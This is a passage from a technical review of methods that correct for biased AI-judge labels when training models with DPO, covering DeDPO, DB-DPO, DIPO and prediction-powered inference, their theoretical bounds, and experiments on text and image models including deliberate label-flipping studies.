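Pham and colleagues prove that the squared error of DeDPO's learned log-odds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(n+N)$, however biased the judge is. They assume random labelling with a known probability, a judge fixed independently of the training labels, bounded log-odds and a model class of limited complexity. They also assume that training finds the minimum of the loss and that the model class satisfies an optimality condition, which can fail for neural networks.

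The bound counts human and judge labels equally in the total $n+N$, but the constant in its proof grows with the square of the amplification factor $1/\lambda$. With 1,250 human labels, raising the total from 5,000 pairs to 50,000 raises that factor from 4 to 40 and makes the bound ten times worse. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that extra judge labels help when the number of human labels stays fixed, though it doesn't show that they do harm, since an upper bound can be loose.

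The independence assumption fails when the judge is tuned on the same human labels used to measure its errors. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the judge on the 250 human labels in the example until it reproduces all of them, without getting better on other pairs. Then $z - \hat z$ is zero on every human-labelled pair and the correction vanishes. The judge's bias on the other 750 pairs remains, and the training targets average 40%, as they do under pooling. Pham and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their tests the correction helped least when the labels came from self-training. A judge whose prompt contains some of the human-labelled comparisons has a milder form of the problem. To avoid it, the developer can split the human labels, tune the judge on one part and measure its errors on the other. The parts can then swap roles so that every label is used for both purposes.

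For DB-DPO, the December 2026 version of Xia and colleagues' paper bounds the reward that the trained model loses compared with the best model DPO could learn from unlimited human labels. The loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate between judge and human labels, $v$ measures the complexity of the model class, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The theorem assumes that people follow a Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards that the trained model can represent. It also assumes that the human-labelled source could have produced any response in the judge-labelled data, that very large weights are rare enough, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $\epsilon$.

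The disagreement rate $\nu$ determines how many human labels the correction needs. For the same value of the middle term, correcting a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs takes a quarter as many labels as correcting one that disagrees on 40%. If the weights are known exactly, the bound goes to zero as both datasets grow, even if the judge never improves. But $\nu$ is the worst rate over all kinds of pair, so for a judge that errs mainly on concise-versus-long pairs, it is the rate for those pairs, which is 48% in the example. It can also rarely be close to zero, because people disagree with each other. When they split 70 to 30, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite still disagrees with 30% of individual labels.

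Because of the fourth roots, halving a term takes 16 times as many labels. Under further conditions the roots become square roots and the factor falls to 4. Xia and colleagues verify those conditions for networks such as a Transformer with frozen pretrained layers and a trainable linear reward head, which is a much simpler setting than fine-tuning a whole language model. Any particular long response also has a tiny probability, which makes $1/\epsilon$ extremely large. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks, but its numerical value is of no practical use.

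DIPO's bound has no such factor. Its statistical part shrinks with the square root of the number of human labels, and the judge's error appears only multiplied by the error in the weights. The bound also includes a separate term for how far training stops short of the optimum, which the theorem does not show to be small. Xia and colleagues also prove that a version of DIPO's estimate has the lowest possible variance when judge labels vastly outnumber human ones. That result requires the judge's probabilities to approach people's, and it covers only the evaluation of a fixed model, not how efficiently DIPO trains one.

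### How many human labels a judge is worth

None of these bounds gives the number of judge labels needed to replace one human label. For example, DB-DPO's bound is more favourable for a judge that picks labels at random, with a disagreement rate of one half, than for a judge that is always wrong. Yet the always-wrong judge is more useful, because reversing its labels makes them all correct, while random labels carry no information.

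Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample with machine predictions for a large unlabelled one, using the same correction as DeDPO. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) equates it with a method that survey statisticians have used for decades. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added an adjustable weight $c$, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) matches to another classical tool, the generalised regression estimator.

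Suppose the aim is a single average, the fraction of pairs on which people prefer $y_1$. The weighted estimate is

$$\bar z_{\text{human}} + c\,\big(\bar{\hat z}_{\text{judge-only}} - \bar{\hat z}_{\text{human}}\big)$$

where each bar is an average over the pairs named in the subscript. If the judge favours $y_1$ more often on the human-labelled pairs than on the rest, those pairs were probably an unusually good draw for $y_1$, and the estimate moves down. Judge labels help by revealing the luck of the draw. The estimate is unbiased for every fixed $c$, and $c = 0$ ignores the judge.

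Let $a$ be the agreement rate. If both people and the judge choose each side half the time, and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the correlation between their labels is $2a - 1$. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{4n}\left[1 - 2c\,(2a-1) + c^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right)\right]$$

compared with $1/(4n)$ for human labels alone. With unlimited judge labels $n/N$ is zero, and the best weight is $c = 2a - 1$, in line with the general formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive. The judge then multiplies the effective number of human labels by

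$$\frac{1}{1 - (2a-1)^2}$$

The table gives this multiplier, along with the values for an unweighted correction ($c = 1$) and for a dataset with four judge-only pairs per human-labelled pair. A value below 1 means the developer would estimate the average more precisely by ignoring the judge.

| Agreement rate | Unlimited judge labels, best weight | Unlimited judge labels, unweighted | Four per human label, best weight | Four per human label, unweighted |
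|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.07 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.54 |

A judge of ordinary quality adds little to the human labels. If it agrees with humans 63% of the time, 1,000 human labels plus any number of judge labels are only as useful as 1,070 human labels alone. An unweighted correction gives worse results than human labels alone when agreement is below 75%. That threshold rises to 81% when there are four pairs labelled only by the judge for each human label.

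That matters for DB-DPO, whose correction is unweighted. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the deliberately biased judges agreed with the model-generated target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. A developer estimating a single average would do better to discard such a judge's labels. The main comparisons test DB-DPO against pooled training and against training on target labels for every pair, but not against training on the small set of target labels alone. They can therefore show that correction beats pooling, but not that adding the judge's labels improved on using the small set alone.

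Disagreement among people also limits the gain. If every pair splits people 70 to 30, no judge can predict individual labels with more than 70% accuracy, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.19. In the DPO paper's summarisation test, GPT-4 agreed with people between 67% and 70% of the time, which would put the multiplier between 1.13 and 1.19.

The agreement rate determines the multiplier only in this balanced, symmetric case. In general, the correlation between the two sets of labels replaces $2a - 1$. Suppose people prefer the longer response on 80% of pairs and the judge always picks the longer one. They agree on 80% of pairs, for which the table lists a multiplier of 1.56. But the judge's labels add no information here, because a judge that always gives the same answer can't help identify the pairs where people prefer the shorter response.

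This also explains a limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). When a judge is used to measure a model's accuracy, some human labels are needed to remove the judge's bias. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by approving every answer, but its verdicts would then give no information about which answers are correct. The most informative judge with this accuracy makes all its mistakes by rejecting correct answers, and the correlation formula then gives a multiplier of 1.8. When the model and the judge both have accuracy $p$, the formula gives $2p$, which never exceeds 2.

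The multiplier of 2.78 at 90% agreement is consistent with this bound. When preference labels are balanced, a judge that always gives the same answer reaches only 50% agreement, so 90% agreement is far more informative than it would be in Dorner and colleagues' setting. With balanced labels, the multiplier passes 2 at about 85% agreement.

### From an average to a trained model

Each DPO training step averages the gradient of the loss over pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for smooth convex losses, including logistic regression, the same analysis holds with gradients in place of labels. The gain depends on how strongly the gradients from human labels correlate with those from judge labels. At the start of DPO training all margins are zero, so switching which response won changes only the sign of a pair's gradient. The table is a fair guide at that stage if the judge's agreement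 rate is similar across kinds of pair. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves that, with a randomly chosen labelled subset and some technical conditions, PPI can reach the lowest possible large-sample variance for a broad class of estimation problems.

The adjustable weight also applies to DPO. Rearranging DeDPO's loss shows that it already contains one, equal to $N/(n+N)$, or 0.75 when 25% of the labels are human. The half-and-half batches in Pham and colleagues' runs lower it to 0.5. Their judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, agreed with people on about 83% of pairs in one dataset. At that rate, the best weight for estimating a single average is also about 0.5, so the batches were close to ideal, apparently by luck. By the same calculation, adding the judge's labels made the 1,250 human labels equivalent to about 1,860, yet DeDPO's automatic scores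 came close to those of a model trained on 5,000 human labels. Either judge labels help DPO more than they help in estimating an average, or the scores are too coarse to show the difference.

The argument is much less secure for neural networks than for convex losses. A large model can fit individual pairs instead of averaging over similar ones. As with robust DPO, the loss on an isolated pair can then fall without limit, so the model may keep increasing its margin on a single human-labelled pair with a target of 4. The correction reaches pairs labelled only by the judge only if the model generalises from the disagreements, for instance by learning that people like concise answers more than the judge does. The theorem for DeDPO assumes bounded log-odds, which rules out runaway margins. In practice, a developer has to prevent them by stopping training early or limiting the amplification.

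Human labels correct a judge's bias most easily when the bias is broad. A preference for longer responses affects thousands of pairs, and a few hundred human labels will measure it well. A bias confined to questions about tax law may appear in only five human-labelled pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on a fifth of such pairs, the estimated correction has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also expect the correction to work less well when errors are specific to individual pairs, and they don't claim that it is always harmless in a finite sample.

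Pooling can therefore be better when the bias is small and there are few human labels. Suppose people choose one side of a certain kind of pair 50% of the time, the judge chooses it 55% of the time, and they agree on 80% of pairs. With a human share of 25%, the best-weighted correction gives a more accurate average than pooling only once people have labelled about 85 pairs of that kind. If the judge chooses that side 70% of the time, about five labelled pairs are enough.

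## Experiments that vary the share of human labels

A developer can compare correction with pooling by fixing the size of a dataset, varying how many of its labels come from people, and training on each version both ways. Xia and colleagues did this for text, using models in place of people, and Pham and colleagues did it for images with labels from real people. In both studies, corrected DPO scored above pooled DPO in every comparison, though sometimes by a negligible amount. Only Pham and colleagues also trained a model on the small human set alone, so only their study can show whether the judge's labels were worth adding.

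### Text models and deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues wanted full control over each judge's bias, so they used weak models as judges and overrode the models' choices on some pairs with a fixed rule.

| | Sentiment | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a film review positively | Summarise a Reddit post | Reply to a single message |
| Source of proxy human labels | A sentiment classifier | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
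| Judge | Another sentiment classifier, built for tweets | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Built-in bias | Picks the first-listed review if its two scores are within 0.5 | Picks the longer summary if lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | Picks the response more probable under Qwen3-1.7B itself, if the difference is large |
| Agreement rate | 63.0% | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Model trained | GPT-Neo 125M | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
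| Training prompts | 5,000 | 14,764 | 12,478 |
| Test prompts | 5,000 | 5,888 | 2,602 |

Xia and colleagues used no human labels in this study. They replaced the human choices in the Reddit and dialogue datasets with those of Haiku, an Anthropic model. This has the practical advantage that Haiku can grade the trained models by the same standard it used to label the data. With these labels, the experiments measure how well a method recovers Haiku's preferences from a mixture dominated by another model's.

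The agreement rates in Xia and colleagues' experiments look realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an unmodified judge, matches 68.34% of human choices in a public set of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. But people often disagree with each other, so a good part of GPT-5.2's 32% disagreement is probably human inconsistency. Haiku is a single labeller and presumably more consistent, so more of the 33% to 37% disagreement in Xia and colleagues' experiments would come from the judges' built-in rules. Their judges are therefore probably more biased than an ordinary judge with the same agreement rate.

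In the main comparison, a fifth of the training pairs had proxy human labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model's continuations for sentiment, the dataset's reference summaries for summarisation, and the dataset's preferred replies for dialogue. The starting model had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

| Task and scorer | Starting model | Pooled DPO | DB-DPO | Proxy labels on every pair |
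|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, same classifier as the labels | 50.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summarisation, Haiku | 49.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summarisation, GPT-6 Luna | 48.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 51.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 52.5% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

By the labeller's own scoring, DB-DPO closed 55% of the gap between pooled training and full proxy labelling for sentiment, 29% for summarisation and 35% for dialogue. The margins of error, about 1 point for the first two tasks and 2 points for dialogue, cover only the choice of test prompts. Each score comes from a single trained model, so a second training run could shift the results further.

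GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had no part in producing the labels. When it does the scoring, DB-DPO's advantage shrinks from 2.8 points to 2.2 in summarisation and from 2.6 to 1.6 in dialogue. The advantage of full proxy labelling over pooling in summarisation shrinks more, from 9.8 points to 5.2. Nearly half of that apparent gain from Haiku's labels was closer agreement with Haiku's own preferences, which GPT-6 Luna didn't share.

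### Raising the proxy share from 5% to 30%

For summarisation, Xia and colleagues also varied the proxy share, the fraction of training comparisons with a proxy human label. They kept the pool at 14,764 prompts, so each added proxy label replaced a judge label.

| Proxy share | Proxy labels (approx.) | Pooled DPO, Haiku | DB-DPO, Haiku | Pooled DPO, GPT-6 Luna | DB-DPO, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
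| 5% | 740 | 67.10% | 69.50% | 69.48% | 69.89% |
| 10% | 1,480 | 67.87% | 73.35% | 70.30% | 72.50% |
| 20% | 2,950 | 71.81% | 74.59% | 71.94% | 74.10% |
| 30% | 4,430 | 72.49% | 76.25% | 72.86% | 74.80% |
| 100% | 14,764 | 81.56% | – | 77.16% | – |

Both methods improve at every step, as expected from theory. DB-DPO with a 10% share does slightly better than pooling with 30% under Haiku and about as well under GPT-6 Luna, so in this range the correction helped about as much as tripling the proxy labels. At 5% it helped much less, and the two methods differ by only 0.4 points under GPT-6 Luna. At that share, about 740 labels contain roughly 270 disagreements with the judge, and each disagreement has 19 times the weight of a judge-labelled pair in the loss, so the estimate of the judge's bias is bound to be rough.

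Pooled DPO does surprisingly well at a share of 5%, winning 67% of the time. The starting model wins 50% of the time and the fully labelled one 82%, so pooled DPO achieved more than half of the possible improvement even though 95% of its labels came from a judge that is wrong on more than a third of pairs. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may still learn a good deal from the judge's labels on summaries of similar length, where the rule doesn't apply. Or the 740 proxy labels may have produced most of the improvement by themselves.

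The study can't distinguish these, because it includes no model trained on the small proxy set alone or on judge labels alone. The earlier calculation for a single average therefore suggests that a developer with 2,950 proxy labels might have done as well by discarding the other 11,800 pairs.

The two kinds of pair also contain different responses. The proxy-labelled summaries come from the existing dataset, while the judge-labelled ones come from the starting model, so raising the share changes the text as well as the labels. DB-DPO's density-ratio weights are supposed to adjust for this, but Xia and colleagues clipped them as tightly as DIPO's. Replacing the estimated ratio with 1 lowered the result by only about half a point under either scorer, which is within the margin of error. Without the reweighting, DB-DPO kept about three quarters of its lead over pooling.

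DIPO, the variant that generates new responses throughout training, behaved less predictably. At a 20% share, it beat its uncorrected counterpart, online IPO, by 4.3 points under Haiku but scored 0.6 points lower under GPT-6 Luna. More proxy labels didn't help. As the share rose from 5% to 30%, DIPO's score fell from 68.98% to 68.16% under Haiku and from 68.16% to 63.50% under GPT-6 Luna. The final GPT-6 Luna score is 5.3 points below that of online IPO with the same labels. This is the only clear case in the study where correction made the model worse, at least as judged by an outside evaluator. Xia and colleagues don't explain the decline.

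DIPO+ adds a term that uses the proxy labels directly. At a 20% share, this term raised the Haiku score from 69.83% to 75.75%, a larger gain than the correction had brought. Some of the gain may come from DIPO+'s weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Still, this is the study's closest test of what a small set of proxy labels can do without the judge, and the result favours the small set. Under GPT-6 Luna, DIPO+ stays near 72% at every share from 5% to 30%, so the value of additional labels again depends on which model does the scoring.

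### Image models with labels from people

Pham and colleagues took their human labels from two public datasets. In Pick-a-Pic v2, users of a free web application typed a prompt, saw two images and chose the better one. In HPDv2, annotators ranked images that different generators had made for the same prompt. The researchers took 5,000 pairs from each dataset, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. Its labels matched the human ones on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs.

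They then fine-tuned two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, and tested them on 1,632 prompts from a separate benchmark. Three automatic scorers, all trained on human judgements, graded the images. The table shows results from two of them, PickScore and ImageReward. The PickScore figure is an average score, and the ImageReward figure is the percentage of prompts on which a method's image ranked first among five methods. The fifth method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

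| Dataset, model and measure | 1,250 human labels alone | Pooled with 3,750 judge labels | Corrected (DeDPO) | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5, PickScore | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5, ImageReward | 16.0% | 19.4% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL, PickScore | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL, ImageReward | 18.7% | 19.6% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
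| HPDv2, SD1.5, PickScore | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5, ImageReward | 18.2% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| HPDv2, SDXL, PickScore | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |
| HPDv2, SDXL, ImageReward | 17.8% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 23.4% |

Here the judge's labels did help. Corrected training beat training on the 1,250 human labels alone in all four settings and on all three measures. Compared with the human labels alone, pooling raised seven of the eight scores in the table and all four from the third scorer, HPSv3, though one of those rose by only 0.01. The remaining score, PickScore in one setting, fell from 21.76 to 21.71, a drop several times the variation between random seeds. So a judge that agrees with people at least 83% of the time can be worth adding even without correction.

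The half-and-half batches, however, gave the human labels half the weight in the loss, although they were a quarter of the data. A developer who simply shuffled the labels together would give the judge's labels three quarters of the weight, and would probably see more of the judge's bias in the result.

The correction helped most where the judge was least reliable. On Pick-a-Pic, it raised PickScore by about 0.2 over pooling. On HPDv2, the gain was only 0.02 or 0.03, hardly more than the variation between seeds. Pham and colleagues describe the smaller PickScore and HPSv3 differences there as a match within error bars.

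On PickScore, the corrected mix was level with or slightly ahead of 5,000 human labels, but that measure isn't always sensitive to the number of human labels. With SD1.5 on HPDv2, 5,000 human labels scored exactly the same as 1,250. ImageReward was sensitive to the number in every setting, and on that measure full human labelling beat the corrected mix each time, by a wide margin in one case (26.9% against 22.4%).

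Repetition may also have weakened the 1,250-label baseline. SD1.5 trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 128, which is enough to show each of the 1,250 pairs about 100 times, compared with about 26 times for a set of 5,000. Part of the benefit of adding judge-labelled data could therefore come from the new images rather than the judge's labels.

Pham and colleagues compared DeDPO with several other losses on the same mixture for Pick-a-Pic and SD1.5. Label smoothing and Dr. DPO, which are designed for noisy labels, both scored below DeDPO, as one would expect when the errors are mostly in one direction. The doubly robust method of Erhan Xu and colleagues came closest, with a PickScore of 21.85 against DeDPO's 21.91, but it needed more than twice the training time because it generates new images during training.

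### Fewer human labels, or more judge labels

Pham and colleagues also varied the number of human-labelled pairs from 100 to 1,250, keeping the Pick-a-Pic total at 5,000 and using Qwen2.5-VL to label the rest. DeDPO had a higher PickScore than pooling at every setting, and its lead grew as human labels were added. This fits the weak result at a 5% human share in the summarisation sweep. A judge that is right 83% of the time disagrees with only about 17 of 100 human labels, which is very few to estimate its bias from.

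The lead did not keep growing when the human share rose from a quarter to half of the labels. At half, SD1.5 scored 21.70 with pooling and 21.85 with correction, slightly below its 21.71 and 21.91 at a quarter. PixArt-Σ, an image generator built on a transformer, showed the same pattern. The equal batches may be the reason, because they keep human labels at half of the loss regardless of their number. Doubling the human set therefore makes the human labels more varied without giving them more weight. As a result, the image experiments provide little evidence about how quality depends on the weight given to human labels, which is the relationship that the theory of pooling describes.

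The researchers also lowered the share of human labels by keeping the same 1,250 and enlarging the judge-labelled pool from 3,750 pairs to 98,800. Pooled training peaked at 8,800 judge labels and then got worse. Corrected training improved slightly up to 38,800 and declined less than pooled training at 98,800. Even with a correction, adding judge labels evidently stops helping well before the supply runs out.

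The decline cannot be attributed entirely to the judge's labels. Pham and colleagues added pairs in order of PickScore, best first, so the larger pools contain more judge labels but also lower-scoring pairs. A model trained entirely on human labels also got worse as its dataset grew from 5,000 pairs to 100,000. If the mixed runs used the same 1,000 steps with half of each batch judge-labelled, they drew only 64,000 judge-labelled pairs, too few to go through the largest pool once. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found a similar plateau in reward models for text, with almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller seed set.

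### Did PickScore grade its own selection?

Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select the 5,000 pairs in each dataset and to evaluate the trained models, so the evaluation could be criticised as circular. They respond that they never used PickScore to assign training labels, that all methods used the same pairs, and that the test prompts came from elsewhere.

Those points rule out leakage from training to testing, but the evaluation could still favour the corrected method, because PickScore is a model of Pick-a-Pic users' choices. If the pairs it ranks highly are ones where its ranking matches the users' choices, the remaining human labels will agree with PickScore unusually often. A method that follows those labels more closely than pooling does, as the correction is meant to, will then get a higher PickScore. Using the same pairs for every method doesn't remove this advantage.

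The stronger reply is a rerun on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs drawn at random, with no PickScore filter.

| Model and measure | 1,250 human labels alone | Pooled | Corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | 21.67 | 21.69 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| SD1.5, ImageReward | 19.1% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 29.1% |
| PixArt-Σ, PickScore | 22.34 | 22.57 | 22.58 | 22.67 |
| PixArt-Σ, ImageReward | 19.0% | 22.2% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

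The methods rank in the same order in the rerun, and on ImageReward, which wasn't used in the selection, the correction gains about six points over pooling. But its PickScore lead over pooling shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06 for SD1.5 and from 0.06 to 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. Noisier labels may explain some of this, since the lead of 5,000 human labels over pooling also shrinks for SD1.5. The filter therefore doesn't explain why DeDPO wins, but the PickScore margins in the main table are larger than a developer with unfiltered data should expect. The small drop from pooling also disappears in the rerun.

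Human ratings avoid the problem. For each comparison, about 20 raters judged around 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made each image. The table gives the percentage of non-tied ratings that favoured the first-named model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Corrected over pooled | 5,000 human labels over corrected | 5,000 human labels over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7–60.8) | 53.7% (49.4–57.8) | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |
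| General preference | 54.1% (50.4–57.7) | 54.0% (50.1–57.9) | 56.3% (51.5–60.9) |
| Following the prompt | 53.4% (49.0–57.8) | 51.0% (44.3–57.5) | 58.6% (53.0–63.7) |

Raters preferred the corrected model to the pooled one, clearly for visual quality and narrowly overall. They also leaned towards the model trained entirely on human labels over the one trained on the corrected mix, although the two had equal PickScore results. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they appear to treat the ratings as independent even though the same 20 or so people gave all of them. The raters never saw images from the model trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so the evidence that judge labels helped comes entirely from automatic scorers.

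### Language models with labels from people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides a text comparison that starts from people's choices. (This group is different from the two led by other researchers named Xu.) The paper mainly studies how to choose which pairs people should label, but its baselines include one that replaces a small, randomly chosen share of the judge's labels with human labels. The prompts and responses stay the same throughout, so only the source of the labels changes.

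The experiments used 161,000 dialogue pairs from Anthropic and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini was the judge, and Qwen2.5-3B was trained with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on about 4,000 test prompts to give a win rate. In the mixtures, human labels made up 6% of the dialogue labels (roughly 9,700) and 7% of the summary labels (roughly 6,500).

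| Training labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Judge plus 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| All human, after relabelling | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues believed that both datasets contain many human mistakes. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They used the relabelled datasets as the source of human labels in all their main experiments, including the mixtures, so some of the labels they counted as human came from the model.

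Compared with the relabelled data, a small share of human labels appears to help a lot. In dialogue, replacing 6% of the judge's labels with human ones closed half of the gap between judge-only and fully human training. The theory of pooling suggests a much smaller effect, since this should move the average preference only 6% of the way. The 3.3-point gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of test prompts, as there were 4,000 of them, but it may be due to chance variation in training, as the paper gives only one figure per method. For summaries with GPT-4o as judge, the whole gap is only one point, too small to show how performance changes with the share of human labels.

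In the last row, training on the labels exactly as people gave them scored 51.0% for dialogue and 59.4% for summaries, within two points of training on GPT-4o's labels alone. GPT-4o's labels may have been as useful as the crowd's. Or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences may be closer to GPT-4o's than to the labellers', in which case its scores would understate the benefit of the human labels. Only ratings from people could settle this, and the study has none. The researchers also did not train a model on the 6% or 7% of human labels alone.

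*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a larger share, but its labels express the preferences of synthetic personas, invented people with written profiles, rather than those of real labellers. Qwen3-4B was both the model being trained and the judge, which supplied probabilities instead of firm choices. When the personas' labels replaced 20% of the judge's probabilities, on pairs chosen by the researchers' selection method, DPO recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement available from replacing all of them. That improvement was modest, roughly one to two points on a 100-point measure of how well the trained model predicts a persona's choices.

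Thirteen people ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited each persona. The model with a random 20% of true labels came first 14.7% of the time, well below the fully labelled model's 37.9%.

Ding and colleagues also tried a correction in the style of prediction-powered inference. The average result was about the same as when they used the judge's probabilities directly, but results improved for the tenth of personas whom the model predicted worst. DB-DPO and DeDPO, by contrast, showed steady gains. The difference may be due to the judge Ding and colleagues used, which had no shared bias deliberately built into it. Errors that differ from persona to persona can largely cancel in an average while still harming individuals.

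Two further studies use human labels to improve the judge's labels instead of mixing the two. Both use a limited set of labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and then use the probe to label the training pairs. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the judge's stated verdicts in four of five comparisons and tied in the fifth. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), DPO with probe labels did worse than DPO with 50,000 original labels, but clearly better than DPO with random ones, in a small human evaluation on Anthropic's dialogue data.

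## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

A real judge makes an unknown number of mistakes of unknown kinds, so it is hard to tell how much damage each kind does. Some researchers therefore start from labels they trust, reverse a known fraction of them, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. They reverse labels at random to simulate label noise, or by a rule, such as making shorter responses win, to simulate judge bias.

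Researchers measure the damage from corrupted labels in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the fraction of test pairs with uncorrupted labels that the trained model puts in the right order. Random guessing would score 50%. Win rate is the fraction of comparisons in which an AI judge prefers the trained model's response to another model's.

### A few patterned flips can outweigh many random ones

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed some of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, at random or by a rule that favoured shorter responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO, with Dr. DPO and with their own loss, GAPO. The table gives ranking accuracy on the dataset's test pairs.

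| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

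Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point. Flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve points, more than flipping 40% at random did. The exact figures are unreliable, since accuracy under the length rule rises when the share of flipped labels goes from 10% to 20%, but the gap between random and length-based flipping is too large for that to explain. This fits the theory of pooled labels, in which random flips weaken a preference and patterned ones can reverse it.

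Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. Under the length rule, it fell below DPO from 20% onwards and did worse than chance at 40%. Its formula predicts this, because the formula amplifies whatever most labels favour.

GAPO nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose own margins fall furthest. It held up best under the length rule, though at 40% corruption it only matched DPO. It is weak at detecting wrong labels. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights had 30% of their labels flipped, compared with 17% for the fifth with the highest weights.

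The table also shows that a loss can score higher than DPO on noisy labels without tolerating noise any better. As random flips rose from 0% to 40% of labels, DPO's score fell 6.3 points, GAPO's 7.0 and Dr. DPO's 7.4. GAPO and Dr. DPO, the two losses meant to tolerate noise, already scored higher than DPO with no flips. One possible reason is that the original labels also contain mistakes. If 20% of them are wrong, the "0%" row already has a 20% error rate, and flipping a random 20% of labels raises it to 32%.

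Cho and colleagues found much the same with Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark with an AI judge, from 35.7% to 27.8%. The win rate of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO scored higher than SimPO with and without flips, but its win rate fell by slightly more.

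Random flips are still useful for testing whether a loss behaves as its derivation predicts, and for estimating roughly how many extra labels are needed to make up for the noise. They can't show how well a model will do when trained on a particular judge's labels, because a judge's mistakes depend on what the responses look like. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs may therefore do far more harm than flipping 20% of labels at random.

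### How long the model trains

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures each model's win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels for two passes over the data, so 50% means no loss of quality. After two passes, plain DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% with no labels flipped to 34.5% at the highest flip rate. The paper's own method, RW-DPO, stayed between 52.8% and 55.1% at every flip rate. After one pass, however, RW-DPO fell from 48.8% to 31.6%, while plain DPO fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%.

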